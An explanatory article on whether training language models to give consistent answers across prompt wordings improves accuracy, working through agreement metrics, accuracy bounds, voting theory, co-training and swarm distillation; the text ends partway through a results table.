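# Does training language models to agree across prompts cost accuracy? Evidence from unsupervised methods

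## What agreement and accuracy measure, and how they come apart

A large language model writes text in reply to a prompt, and the reply often depends on the prompt's exact wording. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, gave Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, one medical exam question with several differently worded instructions. The question asks where blood holds the least oxygen, both before and after an exercise stress test, and offers four options. When told only to choose the correct option, Phi-3 Mini picked the inferior vena cava. When told to read carefully and pick the best answer, it picked the coronary sinus, which is correct. When told to answer as a physician sitting a licensing exam, it picked the inferior vena cava again.

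Consistency training is meant to remove this variation. It runs several versions of the same input through an existing model (the base model) and adjusts the model so that its outputs become more similar. The versions are usually prompt variations, which are different wordings or templates for the same question. Much of this training is unsupervised, meaning that it uses questions without their correct answers. The appeal is mostly practical. Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* that drafting a few prompts for a task costs far less than labelling thousands of examples. The model's own outputs replace the labels. The answer to one wording can serve as the target for another, or the answer that most wordings produce (the consensus answer) can serve as a pseudo-label, a stand-in for the correct answer.

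"Unsupervised" describes only the training step, so a method can still use labels elsewhere. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) train without labels but use scores on labelled validation data to decide which version of the model to keep. Zhou and colleagues choose among checkpoints (saved states of the model during training) without labels, but they tuned their training settings on one dataset's labelled validation set. Fewer methods meet the stricter standard of using no labels at any stage.

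The procedure does not reward answers for being correct, so researchers need to measure whether the trained model gets more questions right separately from whether its answers now match. Most experiments have used open models with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and tasks with short answers.

### How sensitive models are to wording

Larger models still lose accuracy when prompts are altered in ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 78.64% on the original prompts. Typos lowered its accuracy by 4.28 percentage points, stray runs of spaces by 6.49, and the most harmful kind of paraphrase by only 0.38. OpenAI's GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, averaged 73.97% on the original prompts and lost 9.32 points with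 typos and up to 5.66 with paraphrases. Some open models lost much more. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.48% to 21.87% when the prompt had extra quotation marks at each end.

The typo condition is harsh because, by default, each word has a 50% chance of being misspelled. The questions still remained answerable. A language-model judge checked 2,400 examples of the riskiest alterations and found five that had lost information needed to answer the question. The paraphrase results may overstate how well models perform, because another language model, GPT-4o, wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suspect that model-written questions are easier for models to answer.

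A paraphrase that lowers accuracy by 0.38 points on average may still flip many individual answers, because flips from wrong to right can offset flips from right to wrong. The drop in accuracy therefore does not measure disagreement. Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into two parts: one from some questions being harder than others, and one from answers to the same question switching between right and wrong as the prompt changes. The second part made up roughly half of the total in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because the team ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs.

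Measured sensitivity to prompt changes also depends on the answer format. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added a single irrelevant word, such as "banana", to the end of 900 questions and forced seven models to answer in one token (a word or a piece of one). Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from 59.1% to 45.9%, and GPT-5-nano from 64.7% to 60.3%. When the models could answer freely, the effects shrank and most were no longer statistically significant. Some of the measured sensitivity therefore probably comes from forcing a short answer, and most consistency-training experiments use that format too.

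### Counting agreement

In their survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found that researchers define consistency narrowly and sometimes in contradictory ways. They also found that some tests reword the input, while others draw several outputs from an identical input. Tests of agreement across prompts are of the first kind.

The simplest measure is observed agreement, written P_o. Suppose V prompt variations put the same question, and n_c of them get answer c. The agreement on that question is

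P_i = Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / V(V − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible answers. This is the chance that two different prompt variations, picked at random, get the same answer. P_o is the average of P_i over all questions.

For the stress-test question, for example, Hariprasad used five wordings. Phi-3 Mini chose the coronary sinus under three and the inferior vena cava under two, so P_i is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 8/20, or 0.4. A split of four to one would give 0.6, and a unanimous answer gives 1. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so P_i would still be 0.4 if the model had chosen the inferior vena cava three times and the coronary sinus twice.

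Hariprasad instead reports the share of wordings that produce the most common answer, which is 3/5, or 0.6, for the same question. Both measures rise with consistency, but their scores are not directly comparable.

P_o has an obvious weakness. A model that says "yes" to everything scores a perfect 1, since all its answers match. This can happen in practice through collapse, a training failure in which the model stops using the input or locks onto a wrong answer. Fleiss' kappa, an older statistic for agreement among human raters, corrects for it. Let q_c be the share of all predictions, over every question and every prompt, that go to answer c. If each prompt drew its answers at random with those frequencies, two prompts would match with probability P_e = Σ q_c². Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a fraction of the most that was available:

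κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

For the model that always says "yes", P_o and P_e are both 1, so the formula gives 0/0 and kappa is undefined. Now suppose a model answers 100 questions under each of five prompts, and says "yes" every time except for five "no" answers, each on a different question. P_o is 0.98. Since 99% of the predictions are "yes", P_e is 0.9802 and kappa is about −0.01. The model's answers agree almost perfectly across prompts, but no more than chance would predict. Zhou and colleagues chose their checkpoints by kappa for this reason.

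This correction can also give an accurate model a low kappa. Suppose "yes" was the right answer to all 100 questions. The counts are the same and kappa is still about −0.01, but the model is now 99% accurate. Kappa is low whenever one answer dominates, even if that answer is usually correct. Hejabi and colleagues dropped kappa because of a problem like this and report P_o alongside a measure of correctness instead, which seems sounder. Kappa doesn't measure correctness either. A model that answers "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, unanimously across prompts, has a kappa of 1 even if every answer is wrong.

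### Which accuracy

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the correct label, and a model tested with several prompts has a separate accuracy for each. These accuracies can differ widely. On 200 questions from MedQA, a set drawn from the United States medical licensing exam, Phi-3 Mini scored 44.5%, 44.5%, 42.5%, 26.5% and 48.0% under the five prompt wordings.

- Mean accuracy, the average over prompts, is 41.2%.
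- Median accuracy, the middle value, is 44.5%. Zhou and colleagues use it as a proxy for what a user with one prompt should expect.
- Worst-prompt accuracy is 26.5%, from the wording that told the model to act as a physician. A stricter version picks the worst wording afresh for each question, so that a question counts only if every wording gets it right.
- Majority accuracy, which scores the most common answer to each question, is 48.0%.

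Ensemble accuracy is similar to majority accuracy, but the answer scored is the option with the highest average probability across the prompts. Pooling usually improves accuracy, but not always. Zhou and colleagues found that T0-3B, their base model, had an ensemble accuracy of 69.2% against a median of 64.4% on the WSC dataset, and 46.4% against 50.0% on CB. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, prove that a majority vote can be wrong up to twice as often as its average member, though only in contrived cases. They also show that, under a mild condition, voting improves accuracy little when the members' disagreement rate is low relative to their error rate.

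Consistency training can raise mean accuracy without changing majority accuracy, so the choice of measure affects how it is judged. Suppose a method only made Phi-3 Mini give its own majority answer to every wording of a question. Mean accuracy on these questions would rise from 41.2% to 48.0%, but majority accuracy would stay the same.

Another measure is the spread of scores across prompts. Here, the gap between the best and worst prompt is 21.5 points, almost all of it due to one bad wording, and the standard deviation is 7.6 points. Hejabi and colleagues prefer the standard deviation because a single outlier affects it less. They apply it to F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's uses of a label that are right) with recall (the share of true cases of that label that the model finds). Before any consistency training, their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 scores spanned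 13.5 points across the middle half of prompts on an average dataset.

### What the training adjusts

Training changes a model to reduce a number called the loss. The losses used in consistency training compare probabilities rather than final answers.

A probability distribution over labels gives each possible answer a probability, and these sum to 1, such as 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no". Cross-entropy measures how poorly a model's distribution predicts a target. When the target is a single label, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), measures how far a distribution q departs from a reference distribution p, and is zero only when the two are identical. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares several distributions without using any of them as the reference, by averaging the KL divergence of each one from their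 mean. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's original weights and trains only a small correction to them, which is the product of two thin matrices.

These losses and P_o do not always change together. Suppose one wording gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.49. The divergence between the two distributions is close to zero, but the final answers differ, so the pair counts as a disagreement in P_o. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.99, the divergence is large, but both answers are "yes" and the pair counts as an agreement. Training can therefore reduce its loss substantially without changing many answers, and it can also change many answers by shifting the probabilities only slightly.

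A divergence of zero also doesn't show whether the answer is correct, because the distributions can match while favouring either the right answer or a wrong one.

### A ceiling and no floor

Agreement and accuracy do have one firm connection, and it takes only arithmetic to find. Take two prompts whose answers differ on a share d of the questions, and assume that each question has one correct answer. Where the two answers differ, at most one is right, so the average score of the pair on that question is at most ½. Where they match, both may be right, and the average can reach 1. Mean accuracy is therefore at most

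(1 − d) × 1 + d × ½ = 1 − d/2.

With more than two prompts, the same reasoning applies to every pair. The average disagreement is 1 − P_o, so mean accuracy cannot exceed (1 + P_o)/2. This limit is 70% when P_o is 0.4 and 95% when P_o is 0.9. A tighter limit holds when there are many prompts. On any question, the number of correct answers cannot exceed the size of the largest group of matching answers, so mean accuracy cannot exceed the average share of answers in that group, which is the consistency score that Hariprasad reports.

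Higher agreement raises this ceiling but doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two prompts that always match may always be wrong. Accuracy can even fall as the ceiling rises. Suppose three of five wordings give a wrong answer and two give the right one. P_i is 0.4, the pairwise ceiling is 70%, and accuracy on that question is 40%. If the model is then trained to give the majority answer to all five, P_i rises to 1 and the ceiling to 100%, but accuracy falls to zero. If the three had been right, the same training would have raised accuracy from 60% to 100%. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the answer the model converges on is correct, which can't be determined from agreement alone.

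Madani, Pennock and Flake (2004), in *Co-Validation*, compared two independently trained classifiers on unlabelled data and showed that their disagreement estimates the variance of the error, which is the part that changes from one classifier to the next. Disagreement doesn't capture mistakes that both classifiers always make. Jiang and Baek (2022), in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*, note that two networks can disagree at any rate from zero to twice their error rate. But when they trained a network twice on the same data with different random seeds, the disagreement rate was very close to the error rate. If that held for one model under different prompts, agreement could be used to estimate accuracy without labels.

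### Consistent and wrong

It does not hold in general, and the medical study provides a clear counterexample. Hariprasad gave five small open models 200 questions from each of three medical datasets, in five wordings each, with randomness switched off so that only the wording could change the answer. The MedQA results look like this, with mean accuracy worked out from the scores for each wording:

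| Model | Consistency score | Same answer under all five wordings | Mean accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.888 | 63.5% | 37.0% | 40.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.800 | 41.0% | 42.9% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.776 | 35.0% | 45.7% | 49.0% |
| Meditron-7B | 0.761 | 10.0% | 23.7% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 0.698 | 19.5% | 41.2% | 48.0% |

Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent model on all three datasets, but the least accurate of the four instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests). Meditron was even less accurate, but it was not instruction-tuned and often failed to give a usable answer.

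Gemma 2's consistency score would have allowed a mean accuracy as high as 88.8%, but the model reached 37.0%. Its disagreement across wordings also understated its error rate. It gave the same answer to every wording of 63.5% of the questions, so its answers to any two wordings can have differed on at most 36.5% of them, while its average error rate was 63%.

One question that Gemma 2 got wrong describes a 38-year-old woman with recurrent chest pain that wakes her at night. The symptoms fit Prinzmetal angina, and the correct option is isosorbide dinitrate, a nitrate. Gemma 2 chose propranolol, a beta-blocker, under every wording. It gave the same wrong option all five times on 77 of the 200 MedQA questions. Hariprasad calls this "reliable incorrectness" and worries that a doctor who rephrases a question to check an answer would be falsely reassured.

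The exact ranking of the models deserves less weight than these counts. With 200 questions per dataset, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, the most accurate model, differ significantly in both consistency and accuracy only on MedMCQA. The accuracy difference on MedQA and the consistency difference on PubMedQA just miss statistical significance. The models are also small, and the study did not train any of them for consistency, so comparing them cannot show what happens to a single model as training increases its agreement.

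By the same counts, Gemma 2's unanimous answers were no more accurate than its divided ones. It answered 127 MedQA questions identically under all five wordings and got 50 of them right (39%). On the 73 questions where the wording changed its answer, the majority answer was right 30 times (41%).

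## Why agreement might be expected to bring accuracy

Despite counterexamples like Gemma 2, there is a plausible argument that training a model to agree with itself should make it more accurate:

1. Wrong answers scatter over many possibilities, while right answers recur.
2. The consensus answer is therefore right more often than the answer to an average prompt.
3. Consistency training makes every prompt give the consensus answer.
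4. Mean accuracy therefore rises.

The argument has a good precedent in self-consistency, which samples many answers to one prompt and keeps the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, cites Google's PaLM-540B, which scored 56.5% on a set of school mathematics problems with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains. Consistency training might build a similar gain into the model, so that users need only one prompt.

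### Do wrong answers scatter?

As the textbook points out, voting can work even if the model is right only 30% of the time, provided that its wrong answers are diverse. If the other 70% is split evenly among ten wrong answers, each gets 7% and the right answer wins. With two labels, the only wrong answer gets the whole 70% and wins. Many consistency-training experiments use tasks with only a few labels, so the model's errors are spread over few wrong answers.

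Errors also cluster when more wrong answers are possible. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide, using the formula for P_i on wrong answers only. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, errors spread evenly over the three wrong options would coincide about 33% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, sampled eight times per question, the figure was 65% with reasoning mode off and 77% with it on. On MATH-500, where the model can write any answer, it was 38% with reasoning off and 51% with it on. Reasoning raised the figure in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks.

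Reasoning also made errors rarer, so voting did not become less useful overall. Althoubi drew repeated samples from one prompt. Different wordings might scatter the errors more, although Gemma 2 often chose the same wrong option under every wording.

Different models can share mistakes too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, since someone without labels would not know which model was best. The vote may still have beaten the average model, which is the relevant comparison for the argument about prompts.

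### Gains and losses

Suppose that training works perfectly and every prompt moves to the consensus answer. Accuracy then rises on some questions and falls on others, and over a whole dataset the change in mean accuracy is

P(consensus right) × average share of prompts then wrong − P(consensus wrong) × average share of prompts then right.

The following two cases each have 100 questions, five prompts and two labels.

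| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with 4 of 5 prompts right | 70 | 50 |
| Questions with 2 of 5 prompts right | 30 | 50 |
| Mean accuracy before | 68% | 60% |
| Gain | 0.7 × 0.2 = 14 points | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 points |
| Loss | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12 points | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 points |
| Mean accuracy after | 70% | 50% |
| P_o before and after | 0.54, then 1 | 0.50, then 1 |

Agreement becomes perfect in both cases, but accuracy rises by 2 points in one and falls by 10 in the other. With these splits, training helps only if the consensus is right on more than two thirds of the questions. If it were right on 60 of the 100, mean accuracy would fall from 64% to 60%. The threshold is this high because the correct majorities are large, which leaves few wrong answers to fix, and the wrong majorities are narrow, so many correct answers are lost.

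If labels are available, the change in accuracy can be calculated before any training by subtracting the base model's mean accuracy from its majority accuracy. For the five medical models that Hariprasad tested on MedQA, the gain would be between 2.1 and 6.8 points. Even if every step of the argument holds, though, the trained model only matches what a user could already get by asking the base model five times and taking a vote.

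Voting among a model's sampled answers can raise average accuracy even when it lowers expected accuracy on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled two small models 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains were fewer but larger. The effect seems to depend on difficulty. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that voting helps on easy questions and is neutral or harmful on hard ones.

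Varying the calls did not reliably raise accuracy on legal documents either. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a vote over three varied calls raised the accuracy of four models by 0.19 to 1.11 points on 30 items. On another 93 items, it raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy by 0.36 points but lowered the accuracy of a model called Jev by 1.02 points.

### Prompts as a jury

The classic argument for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and that each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, the majority is less accurate than a single voter, and adding voters lowers its accuracy further.

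For five voters, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are. At p = 0.6 the probability is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.683.

If five voters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time.

Independence is the assumption that prompts break. Five wordings given to one model all go through the same weights, and those weights come from the same training data. If the model has learned a false fact, it will probably repeat it under every wording. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth:

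N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. Eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 votes. The paper also describes an attempt to lower the correlation in competition mathematics by giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards. It didn't work.

Measured correlations are often higher than 0.3. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product data, and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. At 0.53, five prompts would be worth only 1.6 independent votes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 among three trading signals from language models. Their majority vote was 59.9% accurate, about the same as one signal alone, whereas a majority of equally accurate independent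 voters would have reached 64.9%.

The correlation between errors can be low enough for voting to help. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) built three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings on the same underlying model, but gave each a different form of input. Between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were shared with neither of the others, and the majority vote was 87.7% accurate, better than any of the three alone. Changing what information the model receives probably reduces the correlation more than rewording an instruction does.

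Even a low correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate majority. In Case B, if the prompts that err vary at random from question to question, the correlation between two prompts' errors is about −0.04, so by the formula the five prompts are equivalent to six independent votes. Yet the majority scores 50%, well below the 68% that Condorcet's theorem gives for five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is wrong whenever three or more prompts are wrong together, and correlations between pairs don't determine how often that happens.

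### Does training reach the consensus?

The argument also depends on training moving every prompt to the majority answer. But training works on probabilities, which can favour a different answer from the majority vote. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 under three wordings of a question and 0.05 under two others. The majority answer is "yes", but the average probability of "yes" is 0.35, so a method that trains every prompt towards the average would move all five to "no". This would improve accuracy if "no" is correct and reduce it if "yes" is correct.

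Training on some questions also changes the weights the model uses for all the others, so it can change answers that were never put to a vote. If the method takes new votes during training, the consensus answers can change too.

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) nonetheless prove, in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, that making a model consistent improves it in one sense. They call a model coherent if it gives the same distribution over answers to equivalent inputs, such as a question and its paraphrase. Their method replaces the base model with the closest coherent one, as measured by a divergence such as KL. The replacement is never further than the base model from an ideal model that is itself coherent, and it is strictly closer if the base model was incoherent.

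A model can move closer to the ideal in this sense and still become less accurate. Suppose the right answer is "yes", and a model gives it a probability of 0.6 under one wording and 0.1 under another. The model is right under only the first wording, so its accuracy is 50%. The ideal model gives "yes" a probability of 1 under both, and the average KL divergence from it is (−ln 0.6 − ln 0.1)/2 ≈ 1.41. The closest coherent model in KL terms takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives "yes" about 0.29 under both wordings. The divergence falls to −ln 0.29 ≈ 1.24, consistent with the theorem, but the model now answers "no" both times and its accuracy is zero. The lower divergence is a real improvement, since the model was badly overconfident under the second wording, but a score based on final answers would show only the loss of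 accuracy.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) gives a different account of where accuracy could come from. It studies methods that choose answers to many different questions so that the answers predict one another well, which is a broader goal than agreement between rewordings. On this account, the pretrained model supplies the missing supervision because it already prefers some sets of answers over others. The paper's theorem implies that such methods should succeed when that preference closely matches the truth. Consistency then helps to extract what the model has already learned, but it cannot correct a false belief that fits well with the model's other beliefs.

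### When agreement does bound error

Older machine learning research set out conditions under which agreement is firm evidence about accuracy. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) considered web pages that a program can classify either from the words on the page or from the words in links to it. Each source of information is called a view. In co-training, a classifier for each view labels new pages, and those labels become training data for the other classifier.

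Blum and Mitchell assumed that each view is enough to determine the correct label. For their main result, they also assumed that the views are independent given the label. Among course home pages, for example, the words in the links to a page don't help predict the words on it. Under these assumptions, and for types of classifier that can learn from noisy labels, training on unlabelled pages can improve a predictor that is slightly better than chance to any desired accuracy.

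Even then, agreement alone is not enough to identify the right classifier. Blum and Mitchell note that four labellings make the two views agree perfectly: the correct one, its reverse, "positive" for everything and "negative" for everything. The last two correspond to collapse in a language model. Co-training avoids them because the initial predictor already leans towards the correct labelling.

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, turned agreement into a bound on error. Suppose that whenever the second classifier outputs a given label, the first outputs something else at a rate d. Leaving aside sampling error, the first classifier's error rate on items of the matching class is at most

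d / (1 − 2d),

provided that d is below one half for every label. Disagreement of 10% limits the error to 12.5%. Disagreement of 30% limits it only to 75%. The bound holds up to a relabelling, so a few labelled examples are still needed to rule out a classifier that has "yes" and "no" swapped.

The bound works because the two views have only the label in common. If classifiers that look at unrelated evidence keep agreeing, the label must be the reason. Two wordings of a question share nearly everything, including any misleading phrase and the order of the answer options, so the model can give both the same answer for reasons unrelated to which answer is correct. Dasgupta and colleagues concede that their independence assumption is at best approximately true even for the uses they had in mind, and it is far from true for prompt variations.

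Later theory relaxed some of the conditions. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) proves that co-training can improve weak classifiers even if neither view is sufficient alone, as long as the views carry different enough information. Blum and Mitchell point out that unlabelled examples may not help at all if the two views are identical. Variations of a prompt are much closer to identical than a web page and the links to it are.

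### Are stable answers more often right?

Stability doesn't guarantee correctness, so how closely the two go together has to be tested. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) compares several measures of stability across 16 models and six benchmarks. Its own measure, C3, is based on how far the distribution of answers shifts when a neutral sentence on the same topic is added before the question. For example, a question about visitors to Buckingham Palace might follow a remark that many tourists visited an ancient castle that weekend. The paper also measures agreement between answers to paraphrased prompts and between repeated samples from the unchanged prompt.

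The table gives each measure's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher stability score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless measure scores 0.5.

| Benchmark | Neutral sentence added (C3) | Paraphrases | Repeated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.917 | 0.841 | 0.861 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.873 | 0.828 | 0.858 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.847 | 0.778 | 0.812 |
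| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.823 | 0.773 | 0.792 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.722 | 0.634 | 0.643 |
| MMLU statistics (multiple choice) | 0.597 | 0.547 | 0.577 |

Answers that survive rewording are therefore more often right, on average, on all six benchmarks. But paraphrasing was the weakest of the three measures on every benchmark, weaker even than repeating the identical question. Wu and colleagues suspect that the language model that wrote the paraphrases sometimes changed the questions' meaning. The link between stability and accuracy is also weakest on the two multiple-choice sets, which most resemble the tasks in consistency-training experiments. On the statistics questions, the paraphrase score was below 0.5 for five of the 16 models, so their stable answers were, if anything, less likely to be right. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of these questions that models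 consistently got wrong.

Bahuguna found a similar reversal with repeated samples. On the GPQA Diamond questions where its samples agreed most, Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama 3 8B, the figure was only 28.6%, lower than on the questions where its samples agreed least.

Even a strong link between agreement and accuracy would be weak evidence that consistency training improves accuracy. A model may be both consistent and correct on some questions because they are easy, and training it to answer a hard question consistently does not make the question easier. Training towards the consensus also changes nothing where the prompts already agree, so its effect depends entirely on the questions where they disagree. On the MedQA questions where Gemma 2's answers differed across prompts, the average prompt was right about 33% of the time, against 41% for the majority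 answer. The model's potential gain of 3 points comes from this difference.

### How much error comes from wording?

The possible gain also depends on how much of a model's error varies with the wording. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, developed a way to measure this and applied it to models that are now old. They collected 7,782 human-written paraphrases of 1,000 reasoning problems, each with two possible answers. In some problems, the model had to judge whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. In others, it had to choose which of two explanations fits a story better.

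Let θ be the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right. Two paraphrases drawn at random are both right with probability θ² and both wrong with probability (1 − θ)². Averaging the sum over all problems gives the paper's consistency measure:

P_C = E[θ² + (1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)].

With two labels, two wrong answers always match, so P_C measures the same thing as P_o. The term E[θ(1 − θ)] is the variance in correctness that comes from wording. The total variance is A(1 − A), where A is the overall accuracy, so the share due to wording is

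(1 − P_C) / (2A(1 − A)).

For RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that the team trained on each task, accuracy on one of the four datasets was 84.6% and P_C was 90.1%. The share of variance due to differences in wording is therefore 0.099 / (2 × 0.846 × 0.154), or 38%. Across all four datasets, this share ranges from 37% to 45%, not far below the upper limit of about 50% that Romanou and colleagues found for most open models in 2026. Agreement between wordings would not remove the rest of the variance.

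P_C also limits how far accuracy can move. With two labels, giving every paraphrase the majority answer changes a share of answers equal to the smaller of θ and 1 − θ, which is never more than 2θ(1 − θ). Averaged over all problems, this bound is 1 − P_C, so mean accuracy can rise or fall by at most that much. For RoBERTa on that dataset, the limit is 9.9 points.

Srikanth and colleagues also tracked consistency as RoBERTa learned a task from labelled examples. When trained on 5% of the data or less, the model gave the same prediction for every problem, so it was highly consistent and about 50% accurate. As it saw more examples, its accuracy rose and its consistency fell, because it had begun to tell the problems apart.

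## Training every prompt towards the average answer

A method that rewards agreement without labels has to keep the model from giving the same answer to everything, as RoBERTa did early in its training. Most earlier methods avoided this by combining a consistency loss with training on labelled examples. Swarm distillation, which Zhou and colleagues published in December 2022, uses a consistency loss alone.

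They tested swarm distillation on T0, a version of Google's T5 model further trained on many labelled tasks written as prompts. T0 had not been trained on any of the tasks in the experiments. Newer models have long since replaced T0, and swarm distillation worked less well in later runs on some of them.

### One model as teacher and student

Distillation usually trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In swarm distillation there is only one model, and each prompt acts as both teacher and student. Training repeats four steps:

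1. Write out an unlabelled example under every prompt.
2. Run the model on each version and record the probability of each label, rescaled so that the labels sum to 1.
3. Shuffle these predictions at random among the prompts, so that each prompt receives a target that usually came from a different one.
4. Adjust the model so that its output under each prompt moves closer to the target.

For a teacher prompt i and a student prompt j, the loss is the cross-entropy

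L = −Σ q_i(y) log p_j(y),

where q_i(y) is the teacher's rescaled probability for label y, and p_j(y) is the probability that the model writes that label under the student prompt. The two prompts can use different words for the same label. Suppose one prompt asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8. Another asks whether the review is good or bad, and the model gives "good" 0.4 and "bad" 0.6. With the first prompt as teacher, the loss is −0.8 ln 0.4 − 0.2 ln 0.6 ≈ 0.84. It falls to its minimum of about 0.50 when the second prompt also gives "good" 0.8.

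Both sides of this loss depend on the same weights, so the loss could also fall because the teacher's prediction changed. Swarm distillation prevents this by treating q_i as a constant when computing the weight updates, which is called stopping the gradient. The targets still drift during training because the model produces new ones for each batch of examples.

Two further measures are meant to prevent collapse and stop the model from forgetting what it already knows. One is LoRA, which trains a correction to each weight matrix, here with the lowest possible rank (1). This leaves about 1.7 million trainable numbers in a model of 3 billion parameters. The corrections start at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

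The other measure is a rule for choosing a checkpoint without labels. Zhou and colleagues compute Fleiss' kappa on the training questions and keep the checkpoint after which kappa only falls, which is usually the one with the highest kappa. In their experiments, kappa fell steadily whenever a model collapsed. The loss can't be used to choose the checkpoint because it is lowest when the model has collapsed.

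### Why the target is the average

Over many shuffles, each prompt receives targets from all the prompts. Hejabi and colleagues, whose own method trains towards the majority answer, prove that this amounts to training every prompt towards the plain average of the predictions. Let q̄ be the average of the K teacher predictions. For any student prompt j,

(1/K) Σ KL(q_i ‖ p_j) = KL(q̄ ‖ p_j) + (1/K) Σ KL(q_i ‖ q̄).

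The left side is the student's average divergence from its teachers, which differs from the swarm distillation loss only by a constant. Splitting log(q_i/p_j) into log(q_i/q̄) + log(q̄/p_j) and averaging over the teachers gives the right side. The last term measures how far the teachers are from their own average and doesn't depend on the student. Training can therefore lower the left side only by reducing KL(q̄ ‖ p_j), which moves the student towards that average. The same holds for every student prompt, so they all share one target.

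The proof requires constant targets, and stopping the gradient keeps them constant within each update. It also requires equal weights for all the teachers, which the random shuffle provides on average. With unequal weights, the target would be a weighted average.

A minority of confident answers can therefore outweigh the majority. Suppose there are two labels, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.55 under two prompts and 0.05 under a third. The average is about 0.38, so training towards it would give the wrong label under all three prompts.

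Averaging can also correct a wrong majority. If two prompts give the right label a probability of 0.45 and the third gives it 0.95, the average is 0.62, and training would move all three prompts to the right answer. Averaging therefore works better than voting when the more confident prompts are also more likely to be right.

Ensemble accuracy is the accuracy of this average answer, so it measures how good the target is. If training only moved the answer to every prompt to the base model's average, ensemble accuracy would stay the same, and each prompt's accuracy would rise or fall to match it.

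### The 2022 results

Zhou and colleagues used 11 datasets, each with two to four possible labels. In RTE, CB and the three rounds of ANLI, the model decides whether one statement follows from another. In COPA, HellaSwag and Story Cloze, it chooses the best continuation of a text. In WSC and Winogrande, it works out what a word such as "it" refers to, and in WIC, whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The table gives ensemble accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs for the trained models, and Fleiss' kappa before and after swarm distillation. Self-distillation is a control that trains the model on each prompt using only its predictions for that same prompt.

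| Dataset | T0-3B | Self-distillation | Swarm distillation | Kappa before | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 64.6 | 64.9 | 75.2 | 0.644 | 0.662 |
| CB | 46.4 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 0.440 | 0.254 |
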